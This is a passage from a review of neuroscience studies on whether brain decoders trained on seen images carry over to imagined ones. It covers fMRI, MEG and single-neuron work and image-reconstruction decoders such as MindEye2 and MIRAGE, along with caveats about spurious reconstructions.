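*Reconstructing imagined letters from early visual cortex reveals tight topographic correspondence* combines training on seen letters with training on imagined ones. Researchers first trained a network to remove noise from activity recorded while six people saw letters, then used the network's internal features to train a classifier on trials in which they imagined letters. In five of the six people, the classifier beat the chance level of 25% in V1, V2 and V3. In the sixth, it did so only in V2, and barely. This shows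 that features learned from seeing are useful for reading imagined letters, but it is weaker evidence than direct transfer because the classifier was trained with labels for the imagined letters.

Imagining one thing can also make it harder to decode what a person is looking at. *Mental imagery can generate and regulate acquired differential fear conditioned reactivity* describes an experiment in which people looked at one of two striped patches while imagining the other. Decoding accuracy for the viewed patch was lower than when people only looked, falling from 69% to 58% in V2 and from 67% to 60% in V3, but it stayed at 62% in V1. The researchers think the imagined patch disrupted the pattern for the viewed one. The drop could mean that seeing and imagining share a code in V2 and V3, or, more simply, that people paid less attention to the screen when they had something else to do.

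### People without voluntary imagery

People with congenital aphantasia can't form mental images at will, so an instruction to picture something is a particularly doubtful label for what happens next. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Chang and colleagues could still decode from V1 what people with aphantasia had tried to imagine, as they could for people with ordinary imagery.

The groups differed when the researchers tested decoders across seeing and imagining. In people with ordinary imagery, accuracy was 43.9%, well above chance. In aphantasic people it was 26.2%, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 27% of the time. V1 in aphantasic people held readable patterns during both seeing and imagining, but the researchers found no pattern common to the two, much as in the study of rock, paper, scissors.

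A lower gain doesn't explain this very well, because a signal too weak for cross-decoding should also have been hard to read with a decoder trained on attempted imagery. Zhang and colleagues consider an altered code the more natural explanation. A third possibility is that the decoder trained on attempted imagery read something other than a picture, such as how people directed their attention when they tried to follow the instruction. In either case, good within-condition decoding is not enough to show that a person has a mental image.

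A decoder that carries over well from seeing to imagining on average may still fail for some participants. Zhang and colleagues report that people with more vivid imagery tend to have more overlap between seeing and imagining, and that the overlap also varies with vividness from trial to trial. They recommend that researchers report imagery ability alongside decoding results.

### Which part of seeing carries over

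fMRI can't show when two patterns match, because blood oxygen changes over seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity, with a resolution of milliseconds. Dijkstra, Mostert and colleagues (2018), in *Differential temporal dynamics during visual imagery and perception*, used it with 25 people who saw two pictures, drawn from faces and houses, and then a cue telling them which one to imagine. On occasional test trials, participants picked the picture they had imagined from four options, and they chose the right one 90% of the time.

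Decoders could distinguish seen faces from seen houses 73 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and their accuracy peaked at about 90% after 153 milliseconds. For imagined pictures, decoders could first tell the two apart 540 milliseconds after the cue, and accuracy peaked at about 60% (chance was 50%). The researchers then trained a decoder on each moment of seeing and tested it on each moment of imagining.

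Decoders trained on activity around 160 milliseconds, or later than 300 milliseconds, after a picture appeared also worked during imagining. Decoders trained at 90 milliseconds did not work at any moment of imagining. At 210 milliseconds the results were patchy, and smoothing of the data over time may account for the successes. Whether a decoder carries over to imagining therefore depends on which stage of seeing it was trained on. The first stage, when signals from the eye pass through early visual cortex, seems to have little in common with imagining, while later stages have more. But Dijkstra and colleagues point out that imagining might also include brief early-stage activity whose timing varies so much that it disappears when they average over trials.

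Their data also show how the within-imagining baseline can be too low. Decoders trained on seeing could read imagined pictures about 350 milliseconds after the cue, nearly 200 milliseconds before decoders trained on imagining could. The researchers attribute this to the cleaner signal during seeing. Overall, decoders trained on imagining and tested on seeing were more accurate than those trained on seeing and tested on imagining. This surprised the researchers, but later simulations by van den Hurk and Op de Beeck would predict it from the difference in noise.

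The cue came only moments after the pictures, so it is hard to separate imagining a picture from holding it in memory. A decoder couldn't identify the cued picture from a lingering trace of both pictures, but it could from a memory of the cued one. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish such designs from those in which people recall pictures they memorised before the session, and from those in which people imagine something they know only from a word or description.

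*Decoding Images in the Mind's Eye* (Shatek, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2019) used a similar design. Sixteen people looked at two pictures of Santa Claus and two of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, then imagined one of the four, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). Decoders easily distinguished the seen pictures, but decoders trained on these could not distinguish the imagined ones at any moment.

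Decoders trained on imagining also failed for every participant, so this experiment can't show that seeing and imagining have different codes. Shatek and colleagues suggest that the time people took to form an image varied, which would blur the signal, and that 64 electrodes may have been too few. Participants seemed to remember what the pictures looked like, since they rarely confused them with mirror images. Zhang and colleagues report that EEG decoding of imagined content has worked best when it used the strength of certain brain rhythms, a measure that doesn't require each image to form at exactly the same moment.

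If imagining resembles only the later part of seeing, it might have little in common with seeing that stops early. Dijkstra, van Gaal and colleagues tested this with fMRI in 35 people (*No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli*, 2021). They showed a picture of a rooster, a football, a fish or a watering can for about 17 milliseconds, followed by a patch of scrambled pixels called a mask. People could reliably tell whether they had seen an animal or an object when the mask came after a gap of 66 milliseconds, but not when it followed immediately. Researchers think that an immediate mask leaves the first wave of signals from the eye mostly intact but disrupts the feedback that imagining relies on, which runs from later brain areas to earlier ones.

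In part of the left lateral occipital complex, decoders could distinguish pairs of pictures slightly better than chance (50%), with average accuracy of 51.2% for unnoticed pictures, 51.9% for consciously seen ones and 52.8% for imagined ones. Decoders generalized between consciously seen and imagined pictures in several parts of the brain, with peak accuracies of 51% to 52%, but did not generalize between unnoticed and imagined pictures anywhere.

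These results fit the idea that feedback changes the code, and that seeing and imagining are alike partly because both involve feedback. But decoding accuracy for unnoticed pictures was only 1.2 percentage points above chance, which left very little signal to transfer. Decoders also failed to transfer between unnoticed and consciously seen pictures, even though the same pictures reached the eye in both cases, so the failure isn't specific to imagining. Dijkstra and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a real overlap, and that feedback might strengthen a pattern without changing it. Still, transfer was better between conscious seeing and imagining than between either of them and unconscious processing.

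### Content that was not in the training data

A decoder trained to choose between faces and houses can't recognise an imagined bicycle. Horikawa and Kamitani (2017) avoided this limit by training decoders on the brain activity of people looking at pictures to predict features of each picture instead of its category. They took these features from an image-recognition network, in which each layer produces a set of numbers that describe simple visual details in the early layers and more abstract properties in the later ones. To identify an imagined object, they compared the numbers the decoders predicted with those typical of each candidate category. This worked for categories that were not in the decoders' training data.

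Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that participants had first seen example pictures of each category, and that the imagined categories were the same as those in the test session for seen pictures. Participants may therefore have recalled a picture they had seen instead of making up a new one.

Other researchers have trained feature decoders on seen pictures and applied them to the attempted imagery of aphantasic people, using activity from a range of visual areas. Accuracy was only somewhat lower than for people with ordinary imagery. The failure of cross-decoding in the V1 of aphantasic people may therefore not extend to the rest of the visual system, or to every method.

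Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, come closer to testing decoders on scenes that people have never seen. Over about ten sessions in a scanner, six people each viewed more than 8,000 items, which were either photographs or written captions for photographs. Before the first session, each person read a set of captions, chose three and learned a number for each. When one of these numbers appeared in the scanner, the person imagined the matching scene for ten seconds. They had never seen the photographs that these captions described.

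The researchers trained one kind of decoder on photographs, another on captions and a third, which they call modality-agnostic, on both. All three predicted features from pretrained networks, and none was trained on imagining trials. A prediction for an imagined scene counted as correct if it was closer to the features of the right item than to those of another candidate, so chance was 50%. With 73 candidates, average accuracy was 69.4% for decoders trained on photographs, 70% for those trained on captions and 72.5% for those trained on both.

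The modality-agnostic decoders averaged 81.9% on photographs and captions that people saw, which gives a retention ratio of about 0.7. Their advantage over the other decoders on imagined scenes may partly reflect their larger training set. Decoders trained only on captions did as well on imagined scenes as those trained only on photographs, which suggests that much of what carried over was the meaning of the scene, not its appearance. The brain areas where imagined scenes were readable were also a closer match to the areas where photographs and captions shared a code than to those where photographs alone were readable.

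The data used to train the caption decoders may already have included some imagining. Participants sometimes had to compare a caption with the photograph before or after it, and Nikolaus and colleagues note that this may have encouraged them to picture the scenes while reading.

The accuracy figures also depend on a correction, and were much lower without it. Before scoring, the researchers rescaled the predictions for each person's three imagined scenes so that every feature had an average of zero and the same spread. This removes any offset between seen and imagined states, but it also exaggerates the differences among those three scenes. When the decoder only had to tell the three apart, its accuracy rose to 84.5%. Someone with only one imagined state to read can't make this correction.

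## How the brain's code changes from seeing to imagining

Decoders trained on seen pictures transfer only partly to imagined ones. Imagining could reactivate the same neurons more weakly or use different neurons in the same voxels, and brain scans make it hard to tell which. The best evidence for a shared code now comes from single-neuron recordings, while the best evidence for an altered code comes from fitting a mathematical map from activity during seeing to activity during imagining.

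### Neurons that keep their tuning

Varun Wadia and colleagues published *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects* in *Science* in April 2026. They recorded individual neurons in 16 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to monitor their seizures. The neurons were in the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects.

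The researchers first had to work out what these neurons encode when a person sees something. They ran each picture through AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and condensed the activations of one of its later layers into 50 numbers. Each picture became a point in a 50-dimensional space where objects with similar features lie close together. For each neuron, they then looked for a direction in this space, or axis, along which its firing rate rose steadily:

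firing rate = a · f + b

Here f is the picture's list of 50 features, a is the neuron's list of weights for those features, and b is a constant. The further a picture lies along the neuron's axis, the faster the neuron fires. If two pictures differ only in directions at right angles to the axis, the neuron fires at the same rate for both. Doris Tsao, a senior author of the study, had earlier found this axis code in other primates, according to Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026).

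About 80% of the visually responsive neurons (367 of 456) followed the axis code. *How we imagine* (Wadia, 2024), the doctoral thesis behind the study, describes one neuron that seemed to respond to a category but also fired for a few objects outside it. The objects' positions along the neuron's axis separated those it responded to most from those it responded to least, which no verbal label could do. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* also reports axis coding in 41% of responsive recording channels in the human left fusiform gyrus and 44% in the right.

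If imagining uses the same code, a neuron should fire according to where the imagined object lies on the axis that the researchers fitted during seeing. The researchers tested this in six of the patients. In the version described in Wadia's thesis, patients viewed 500 pictures in the morning, which the researchers used to find each neuron's axis. They then chose six to eight objects spread along one neuron's axis. Later, each patient looked at two of these objects several times, spent 30 seconds on a visual puzzle, and then imagined the two in turn with closed eyes, for five seconds at a time.

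Wadia and colleagues recorded 107 axis-tuned neurons during imagining, and 43 of them (40%) became active again. These neurons fired in proportion to the imagined object's position on the axes they were tuned to during viewing. The thesis covers five patients and counts 44 of 92 neurons as reactivated. It found no such relationship at right angles to the axes.

This relationship is stronger evidence for a shared code than the 40% figure. In the thesis, a neuron counted as reactivated if its firing rose well above baseline for at least one imagined object, or if it differed reliably between imagined objects. A neuron could meet either condition even if it responded most strongly to quite different objects when they were imagined than when they were seen, so the definition did not guarantee the relationship. The match was still loose. The average correlation between a neuron's responses to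 seen and imagined objects was 0.38, and the correlation was above chance individually for 21 of the 44 neurons.

Generally weaker responses during imagining don't seem to explain the partial overlap, because average responses to seen and imagined objects were comparable. Some neurons responded only to seen objects, some only to imagined ones and some to both. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, a commentary on the study, describes 40% as probably a lower bound, partly because noise hides some reactivation. It also notes that visual features explained the activity better than meaning did. This result helps address a problem in the fMRI studies, where a decoder might have read the general idea of a face instead of an image of one.

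### What the reconstructions add

To reconstruct an object, the researchers used the axis code to infer the object's 50 features from the neurons' firing rates. Each neuron's rate gives one equation about the features, so enough neurons together determine them. In Wadia's thesis, the computer then searched 17,856 pictures that the patients had never seen and returned the one with the closest features. A "reconstruction" is therefore an existing picture of a similar object. Simons Foundation's *Seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (2026) mentions a pot returned for a teacup, and one pair of headphones returned for another.

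According to the Simons Foundation, the researchers reconstructed imagined objects with the mapping they had learned from seen ones, which would directly test whether a decoder carries over. The thesis instead describes a decoder that learned from the responses to all but one of the imagined objects and then predicted the features of the last one. This left only five or seven objects for fitting, and Wadia had to cut the 50 features to five because each session yielded so few neurons. Because the decoder was trained and tested on imagined objects, the result shows that imagined features are readable, but not that a decoder trained on seen objects can read them. The tuning along the viewing axes avoids this problem because the researchers fitted those axes on seen pictures alone.

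The patients may also have been unusually good at imagining. Four of the five in the thesis completed a questionnaire about the vividness of their imagery, and all four scored in the range for hyperphantasia, or near-photographic imagery. The fifth was a visual artist. Wadia acknowledges that the strong match may be limited to such people. The participants in Chang, Zhang and colleagues' *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (2025) were at the opposite extreme, and their seen and imagined patterns in V1 had nothing detectable in common. The patients had also just seen every object they were asked to imagine, so the test concerned recall more than invention. The team's own conference abstract uses the word "recalling" in its title, *A shared code for perceiving and recalling objects in single neurons* (2025).

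### A map from seen to imagined activity

Saha Roy, Breedlove and colleagues (2025), in *A transformation from vision to imagery in the human brain*, used fMRI to test the idea that imagery is just weak vision. They fitted an "imagery transformation", which takes the activity pattern for a seen picture and predicts the pattern for the same picture when a person imagines it:

imagined pattern ≈ M × seen pattern

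M is a table of weights, one for each pair of voxels. It can shrink the whole pattern by a single factor, as it would if imagery were just weak vision. It can also remove dimensions, the independent ways in which the pattern varies from one picture to another, or reorient them, so that a difference between pictures shows up in a different combination of voxels.

An earlier paper, *Do vision and imagery share common principal signal components?* (2024), explains the method. Eight people saw and imagined each of twelve pictures eight times. The pictures were four bars, two crosses, five natural scenes and an artwork. The model compressed the brain activity from seeing a picture into a few numbers, then used them to predict the activity from imagining it. The researchers tried different amounts of compression and kept the one that worked best on data they had not used for fitting. For comparison,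 a second model predicted the activity on one viewing of a picture from the activity on another.

The 2025 paper applies the approach to two datasets. In early visual cortex, imagining halved the number of active dimensions. It also reoriented them, so the imagery dimensions explained only 25% to 50% of the variance in activity during seeing.

If imagining kept the stronger half of the visual dimensions unchanged, those dimensions would explain at least 50% of the variance. A lower figure means that imagining kept weaker dimensions or rotated them. For a single dimension, the share explained is the squared cosine of the angle of rotation, so 50% corresponds to 45 degrees and 25% to 60 degrees. In the cup example, a decoder would be right 92.1% of the time at 45 degrees and 84.1% at 60 degrees, down from 97.7% with no rotation. The typical rotation in the brain may be smaller than these angles,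 because missing dimensions account for some of the lost variance.

The reoriented dimensions still coarsely encode the main features of seen pictures. In the 2024 analysis, the strongest dimension for seeing and the strongest for imagining both tended to separate the bars and crosses from the more natural images. But the two dimensions were not closely aligned in voxel space, so a decoder fitted on one could partly miss the same distinction along the other. Saha Roy and colleagues suggest that this misalignment may stop imagery from interfering with sight.

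Noise could account for some of these changes. When imagined activity is noisy, the best-performing bottleneck tends to be smaller, because weak dimensions are too hard to predict. Noise also makes the direction of each remaining dimension less certain. The comparison model doesn't rule this explanation out, because it predicts activity during seeing, which is much less noisy. With twelve pictures, the analysis also can't find more than eleven dimensions along which activity differs between them.

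### Codes for remembered objects

A memory experiment provides a test less affected by noise. *Transformed Visual Working Memory Representations in Human Occipitotemporal and Posterior Parietal Cortices* (Xu, 2025) reanalysed brain scans of 14 people. On each trial, participants saw a bike, couch, hanger or shoe for half a second and had to remember it for more than 11 seconds. On most trials, pictures of a different kind of object appeared during the delay. Each kind of object was sometimes the one to remember and sometimes the distraction.

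Xu trained decoders on the visible distractors and tested them on the remembered objects, using the same part of the trial for both. In areas V1 to V4, these decoders did no better than chance, although decoders trained on remembered objects worked there. In object-selective areas and parts of the parietal cortex, the decoders trained on distractors beat chance but did worse than those trained on remembered objects.

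A weaker memory signal wouldn't explain this gap, since lower gain alone should hurt both kinds of decoder. Xu also cites simulations in which a difference in noise alone produced no gap between the two. When Xu tested the distractor-trained decoders on the objects to be remembered, while people were first viewing them, the decoders lost no accuracy in V1 to V4 or the object-selective areas, so they hadn't simply learned something peculiar to distractors.

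Decoders trained on distractors also did worse when the delay was blank, including in V1 and V2, which suggests that the distractors themselves did not force the memory into a different form. Xu proposes that people keep only the parts of an image that they need for the task. If so, the change of code may depend on why a person is holding the image in mind, and the results might not apply to imagining for its own sake.

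*Early Visual Cortex Represents Sensory and Mnemonic Orientations in Separate Subspaces with Preserved Geometry* also reports that decoders transfer poorly between seen and remembered orientations. According to the paper, the two occupy separate sets of dimensions but keep the same geometry, so orientations with similar patterns during seeing also have similar patterns in memory.

### Overlap outside the sensory areas

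*Mental imagery and perception overlap within transmodal association networks* (Anderson, Salvo and colleagues, *Neuron*, 2026) compares which brain regions become active during seeing, hearing and imagining. Association networks combine information from several senses and relate it to memory and meaning. An earlier version, *Distinct distributed brain networks dissociate self-generated mental states* (2025), describes the task. Eight people in a scanner read prompts such as "Imagine an art studio", imagined what each one described, and rated how vivid it was. The researchers mapped each person's networks individually because averaging across people can blur neighbouring regions together.

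Imagining scenes activated some of the same regions as seeing them, and imagining speech activated some of the same regions as hearing it. Most of the overlap was in association networks, with relatively little in the nearby sensory areas. Rodrigo Braga, the study's senior author, said in Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026) that this refines but does not refute the theory that imagery reactivates sensory areas.

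The result doesn't show whether imagining uses the same code as seeing or an altered one, because it concerns which regions are active, not the patterns within them. A region may hold a readable pattern without becoming more active overall. The prompts also described general scenes, so people did not have to recall the details of a particular picture, unlike in the experiments by Wadia and by Saha Roy.

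### How far the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies examined different parts of the brain. Wadia and colleagues recorded in a region that represents whole objects, while Saha Roy and colleagues found the halved and reoriented dimensions in early visual cortex. The code may therefore change most in the areas that register fine visual detail. Dijkstra and colleagues' MEG results fit this, since only the earliest stage of seeing failed to carry over to imagining.

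Xu also found some change in object-selective areas, however, so a region's location doesn't fully predict whether its code changes. *Semantic and emotional content of imagined representations in human occipitotemporal cortex* describes an fMRI experiment with 200 stimuli, in which occipitotemporal cortex represented different features of objects when people saw them than when they imagined them.

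The studies also measured different things, and the same brain activity could support both descriptions. Suppose a decoder relies equally on 100 neurons. During imagining, 40 of them respond exactly as they did during seeing, while the other 60 produce only noise. A researcher who examined only the 40 would find a shared code. A researcher who fitted a map to all 100 would find that the code had changed, because the overall pattern has turned by 51 degrees and shrunk to 63% of its strength during seeing.

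In the cup example, the old decoder's readings would fall from +2 and −2 to +0.8 and −0.8, and its accuracy from 97.7% to 78.8%. A new decoder that ignored the 60 uninformative neurons would get 89.7%. So an old decoder can lose much of its accuracy even if every neuron that responds to imagined objects keeps its tuning. Neurons that fire only during imagining would change the direction of the activity pattern further.

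### Putting a map in front of an old decoder

If imagining changes the code in a regular way, a researcher may be able to reverse the change by fitting a map B that turns each imagined pattern into the seen pattern for the same content. The decoder trained on seen patterns can then read the result. B can undo a rotation, but it can't make up for a lower gain, because amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise. B also can't recover a dimension that imagining has removed. If only that dimension distinguished a cup with its handle on the left from one with its handle on the right, the decoder would tell them apart no better than chance.

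For a linear decoder with weights w, adding the map is equivalent to changing the weights:

w · (Bx) = (Bᵀw) · x

Here x is the imagined pattern, and Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. A linear map can therefore never do better than the best linear decoder for imagined states, but one map can work with many decoders. A researcher might fit B on imagined cups, bowls and spoons, then use it with a decoder for kettles without any examples of imagined kettles. This works only if imagining changes the pattern for kettles in the same way as it does for the other objects.

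Fitting B requires pairs of seen and imagined patterns with the same content, so the researcher has to know what at least some of the imagined patterns represent. Saha Roy and colleagues could form these pairs because they had told people which picture to imagine. Without such labels, a researcher could still try to match the overall shape of the two sets of patterns, but this would miss a 180-degree rotation of the cup code.

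If the distances between brain patterns stay the same from seeing to imagining, they can sometimes be used to match the two sets of patterns without labels, just as someone could line up two unlabelled maps of the same country by comparing the distances between towns. Orientations are harder to match. A line looks the same after turning through 180 degrees, so the patterns can form a ring, and an evenly spaced ring fits onto another in any position. In principle, two labelled orientations would be enough to fix the ring's position and direction.

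In practice, a map needs more labels than that. A full map between two sets of 4,096 activations has almost 17 million weights, and twelve pictures can constrain it in at most twelve directions. A bottleneck makes the fitting manageable, but using one means assuming that the change is fairly simple. The researcher should test the map on content left out of the fitting, as well as on new trials, because a map fitted on bars and landscapes may do little more than tell bars from landscapes.

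### What might apply to an artificial network

*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* offers one explanation of the difference between seeing and imagining that doesn't depend on the brain's anatomy. It treats the visual system as a generative model, which represents how objects produce images. Such a model might have a low level for details such as edges and a high level for objects. During seeing, it infers both levels from the image. During imagining, it sets the high level to the state that a particular picture would produce and infers the low level from the high level alone.

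The idea of a cup doesn't specify every edge of a particular cup, so the low level has fewer ways to vary during imagining, while the high level can closely match its state during seeing. This would explain why codes change more in early visual cortex than in later areas. Jesse Breedlove and colleagues had already derived different codes for seen and imagined pictures from an analysis of generative networks, according to Neuroscience News' *Is What I See, What I Imagine?*. The same reasoning could apply to any artificial network that fills in details from a summary. A decoder for the summary's contents should then carry over to imagined states better than a decoder for the details.

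Tsao went further, telling the Simons Foundation that an AI system generating a picture from a prompt uses the same computational process that the team found in the brain. The recordings show that neurons reactivate in an orderly way, but not where the reactivating signal comes from or how it selects the right neurons, so they don't establish this claim.

Other parts of the explanation do depend on anatomy. The brain has feedback connections from later visual areas to earlier ones, and *Laminar dissociation of feedforward and feedback in high-level ventral visual cortex* (2024) separates feedforward from feedback signals by their depth in the cortex. Most language models have no such connections. When they process a word, activity passes only from earlier layers to later ones, and later layers affect earlier ones only through the words the model has already produced. So there is no particular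 reason to expect the first layers of a language model to behave like V1, and researchers have to test each layer separately.

Artificial networks are easier to study in some respects. Researchers can record every unit exactly and rerun the same input, so measurement noise can't hide a unit's activity. If a network predicts the next second of video, researchers can then show it the real second and pair the two states to fit a map between them.

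## Decoders that fill in what the signal lacks

Most of the decoders described so far return a category or a list of features. Many newer ones return a detailed picture, and can do so even when the brain activity holds very little information about it. The missing detail comes from a generator, a network that has learned what pictures tend to look like from a huge number of ordinary ones.

### How a weak signal becomes a sharp picture

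*Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (Feng, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages in which these decoders typically work. The first stage turns brain activity into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes what a picture contains. Many researchers use embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. The second stage passes the embedding to a pretrained generator, usually a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the embedding, until a picture emerges. Researchers usually fit only the first stage to brain data and leave the generator unchanged.

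Suppose a person imagines a surfer, and the resulting activity is weak. The first stage is often a ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. Leaving out a constant, its prediction is always a weighted sum of the embeddings it was trained on:

predicted embedding = m₁z₁ + m₂z₂ + … + m_N z_N

Here z₁ to z_N are the embeddings of the N training pictures, and the weights m₁ to m_N depend on how the new activity relates to the activity for those pictures. Whatever the person imagines, the prediction is a blend of the training pictures' embeddings.

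This matters most when the training pictures cover only a few kinds of content. The usual training set is the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), in which eight people each viewed up to 10,000 different photographs in a scanner. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) found that the embeddings of NSD's captions form about 40 clusters, and that most of these can be described by a single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". A decoder trained on such data tends to predict embeddings close to these clusters, even for content that belongs to none of them. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse".

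Weak activity may therefore be enough to move the embedding towards the surfing pictures. The generator always produces a complete picture, so it adds a wave, a board, a posture and sunlight. The output loses no sharpness as the signal weakens, but Zhang and colleagues explain that it approaches a typical picture of whatever category the first stage has inferred.

A common way of scoring the result can hide the problem. In pairwise identification, the researcher checks whether a reconstruction is closer to the right picture than to another picture from the test set. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories, and the decoder recovers the category but nothing else. Shirakawa and colleagues show that the expected accuracy is then:

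accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

The first term covers comparisons between two pictures from the same category, where the decoder can only guess. In the second term, q is the decoder's accuracy when the pictures come from different categories. If q is 1, overall accuracy is 75% with two categories and 95% with ten, even though the decoder can't tell two pictures of surfers apart.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled activity

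A null-signal control tests how much of a result depends on the brain signal. The researcher replaces the decoder's input with brain activity that contains no information about the target, keeps everything else the same, and sees how much worse the output gets.

Shirakawa and colleagues tried this with Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder for seen pictures. They shuffled each voxel's activity values among the test pictures, separately for each voxel, so that each voxel kept its usual range of values but the pattern across voxels no longer matched any picture. They then had the decoder generate five pictures for each target and kept the one that most resembled it, and some of the results looked convincing.

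Takagi and Nishimoto had used the same best-of-five selection to choose the pictures they presented. The shuffled examples show that pictures selected this way are poor evidence that the decoder used brain activity, because with only a few kinds of picture to draw from, five attempts will often include one of the right kind. The examples don't show that the decoder ignored brain activity.

In another test, Shirakawa and colleagues removed a whole cluster, such as skiing, from the training data and then decoded the brain activity of people looking at skiing pictures. They checked which of the 40 clusters each predicted embedding was closest to. For many of the removed clusters, it was never the right one. Pairwise identification was still often above chance, because a prediction can be closer to the right picture than to a random alternative without being close to either.

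When the researchers gave the generator the correct embeddings, taken directly from the target pictures, it produced pictures with the right subject but a different appearance. Even a perfect first stage would therefore not have recovered what the person saw. An older method, iCNN, did better on this test. It adjusts a picture until the picture's features in an image-recognition network match those decoded from the brain.

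More varied training data might help. In simulations, a linear decoder began to identify clusters it had never been trained on once its training data included enough different clusters. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in the embedding, so the data had to vary along every dimension but did not have to include every combination.

### From seen to imagined pictures

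Those experiments mostly used natural photographs that people were looking at. To test the same kind of decoder on imagined pictures, Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues (2025), in *NSD-Imagery*, scanned the eight NSD participants in another session. Each participant memorised 18 letters, each standing for something to imagine. Six stood for simple shapes and six for complex pictures, the same mix that Saha Roy and colleagues used, and six stood for concepts such as "banana" or "stripes". In some runs, participants saw a picture with its letter. In others, they saw only the letter and an empty frame, and had three seconds to imagine the picture inside it.

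The researchers tested five existing decoders, all trained only on seen pictures from the main NSD sessions. They standardised each voxel's activity within each run, which removes a constant offset between seeing and imagining but can't remove noise. They then showed 500 people a target picture and two reconstructions by the same decoder, one from activity for the target and one from activity for another item of the same type. The raters chose the reconstruction that looked more like the target, so guessing would score 50%. Because both reconstructions came from the same generator, realistic output alone couldn't produce a high score.

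The table shows how often raters chose correctly for four of these decoders and for MIRAGE, a later decoder designed for imagined pictures (Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, 2026, *MIRAGE*). For the fifth decoder, Takagi and Nishimoto's, raters' choices did not differ reliably from chance on either seen or imagined pictures.

| Decoder | Complex, seen | Complex, imagined | Simple, seen | Simple, imagined |
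|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 90.56% | 64.83% | 75.54% | 50.21% |
| MindEye1 | 89.32% | 82.28% | 79.32% | 71.01% |
| Brain Diffuser | 88.46% | 82.70% | 71.79% | 68.20% |
| iCNN | 73.19% | 70.04% | 75.85% | 66.81% |
| MIRAGE | 87.66% | 83.19% | 80.77% | 73.93% |

Of the five decoders, MindEye2 was the best at reconstructing complex pictures when people saw them and the worst when people imagined them. Its reconstructions of imagined shapes were no better than chance. Its retention ratio, the share of its above-chance performance on seen pictures that it keeps on imagined ones, was 0.37 for complex pictures and about 0.01 for shapes. Brain Diffuser's was about 0.84 for both. A decoder's score on seen pictures is therefore a poor guide to its score on imagined ones.

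But some published comparisons of these decoders can mislead, because the overall scores for imagined content include the six concepts, which have no matching score for seen content. Brain Diffuser is slightly ahead of MindEye1 overall (73.95% to 73.00%), but only because it does better on the concepts. On the twelve pictures that people both saw and imagined, MindEye1 is ahead by about one percentage point.

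Brain Diffuser also did better on complex pictures people imagined than on simple shapes they saw. The decoders had learned only from natural photographs, so they tended to turn a black bar into a realistic scene with an edge at the right angle and more or less random content. The angle came from the brain activity, but the rest of the scene probably came from the training data and the generator.

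### Why simpler decoders held up better

Brain Diffuser uses ridge regression for its first stage, while MindEye2 uses a more flexible, nonlinear network. If imagining halves the strength of a pattern, a linear decoder's prediction moves half as far from its average, but in the same direction. A nonlinear network may respond quite differently to the weaker pattern, so its prediction need not shrink in proportion or keep the same direction. The network can also learn quirks of the clean training data that are absent or buried in noise when people imagine.

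The size of the embedding may matter too. MindEye2 guides its generator with about 428,000 predicted numbers, many of which describe particular parts of the picture. Kneeland and colleagues found that these large embeddings tended to break down when decoded from imagined pictures. Brain Diffuser also predicts features of a caption, and earlier brain studies suggest that the meaning of a picture carries over to imagining better than its fine detail does.

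MIRAGE combines these ideas. Separate ridge regressions use brain activity to predict a blurry picture of the layout, an image embedding of only 768 numbers, and an embedding of a caption. The generator uses all three to produce 16 candidate pictures, and MIRAGE picks the one that best matches a further set of features decoded from the same brain activity. This selection doesn't use the target image, unlike the best-of-five selection that Shirakawa and colleagues criticised.

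The researchers replaced or removed parts one at a time to see which mattered. Larger image embeddings made the reconstructions of imagined pictures worse. A large embedding is not always harmful, though, since MIRAGE's caption embedding has almost 100,000 numbers and did not cause the same problem. Removing either the caption or the image embedding also made the reconstructions worse, as did replacing ridge regression with the networks from MindEye1 or MindEye2. But those networks did worse on seen pictures too, so part of their problem may be with new scanning sessions and new kinds of picture, not with imagining in particular.

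MIRAGE's lead may also be smaller on new content. The decoder's weights come entirely from seen pictures, but its design was based on earlier results for the same 18 items, and the researchers chose the strength of the ridge penalty using imagery data from the four NSD participants whose pictures they did not reconstruct.

These results don't settle whether imagining changes the brain's code. Zhang and colleagues note that an altered code could change how the decoders rank, but so could a weaker signal, because some decoders tolerate noise better than others.

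### How much of the picture comes from the brain

The raters' choices show that MIRAGE's reconstructions depend on brain activity. Kneeland and colleagues also reduced the generator's influence until the output was little more than the blurry layout. Raters could still identify the reconstructions, and stronger guidance mainly made them look better.

But the complex pictures had very different subjects, including a surfer, donuts and a bird, so a decoder could do well on them by recovering only the subject. To check whether a decoder recovers more than that, Zhang and colleagues propose running it again on activity from other trials and scoring the results against the original target. Suppose raters identify the decoder's pictures 80% of the time with the right activity, 50% with activity for an unrelated subject and 74% with activity for a different picture of the same subject. The right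 activity then improves identification by 30 percentage points over activity for an unrelated subject, but only 6 of those points depend on anything more specific than the subject.

This measure is new, and nobody has validated it on independent data. Even a clear drop within a subject would not show that each detail in the picture came from the brain. Of the ten imagery-decoding studies Zhang and colleagues examined, one reported a suitable null-signal control in a form readers could fully check, and five did so partly.

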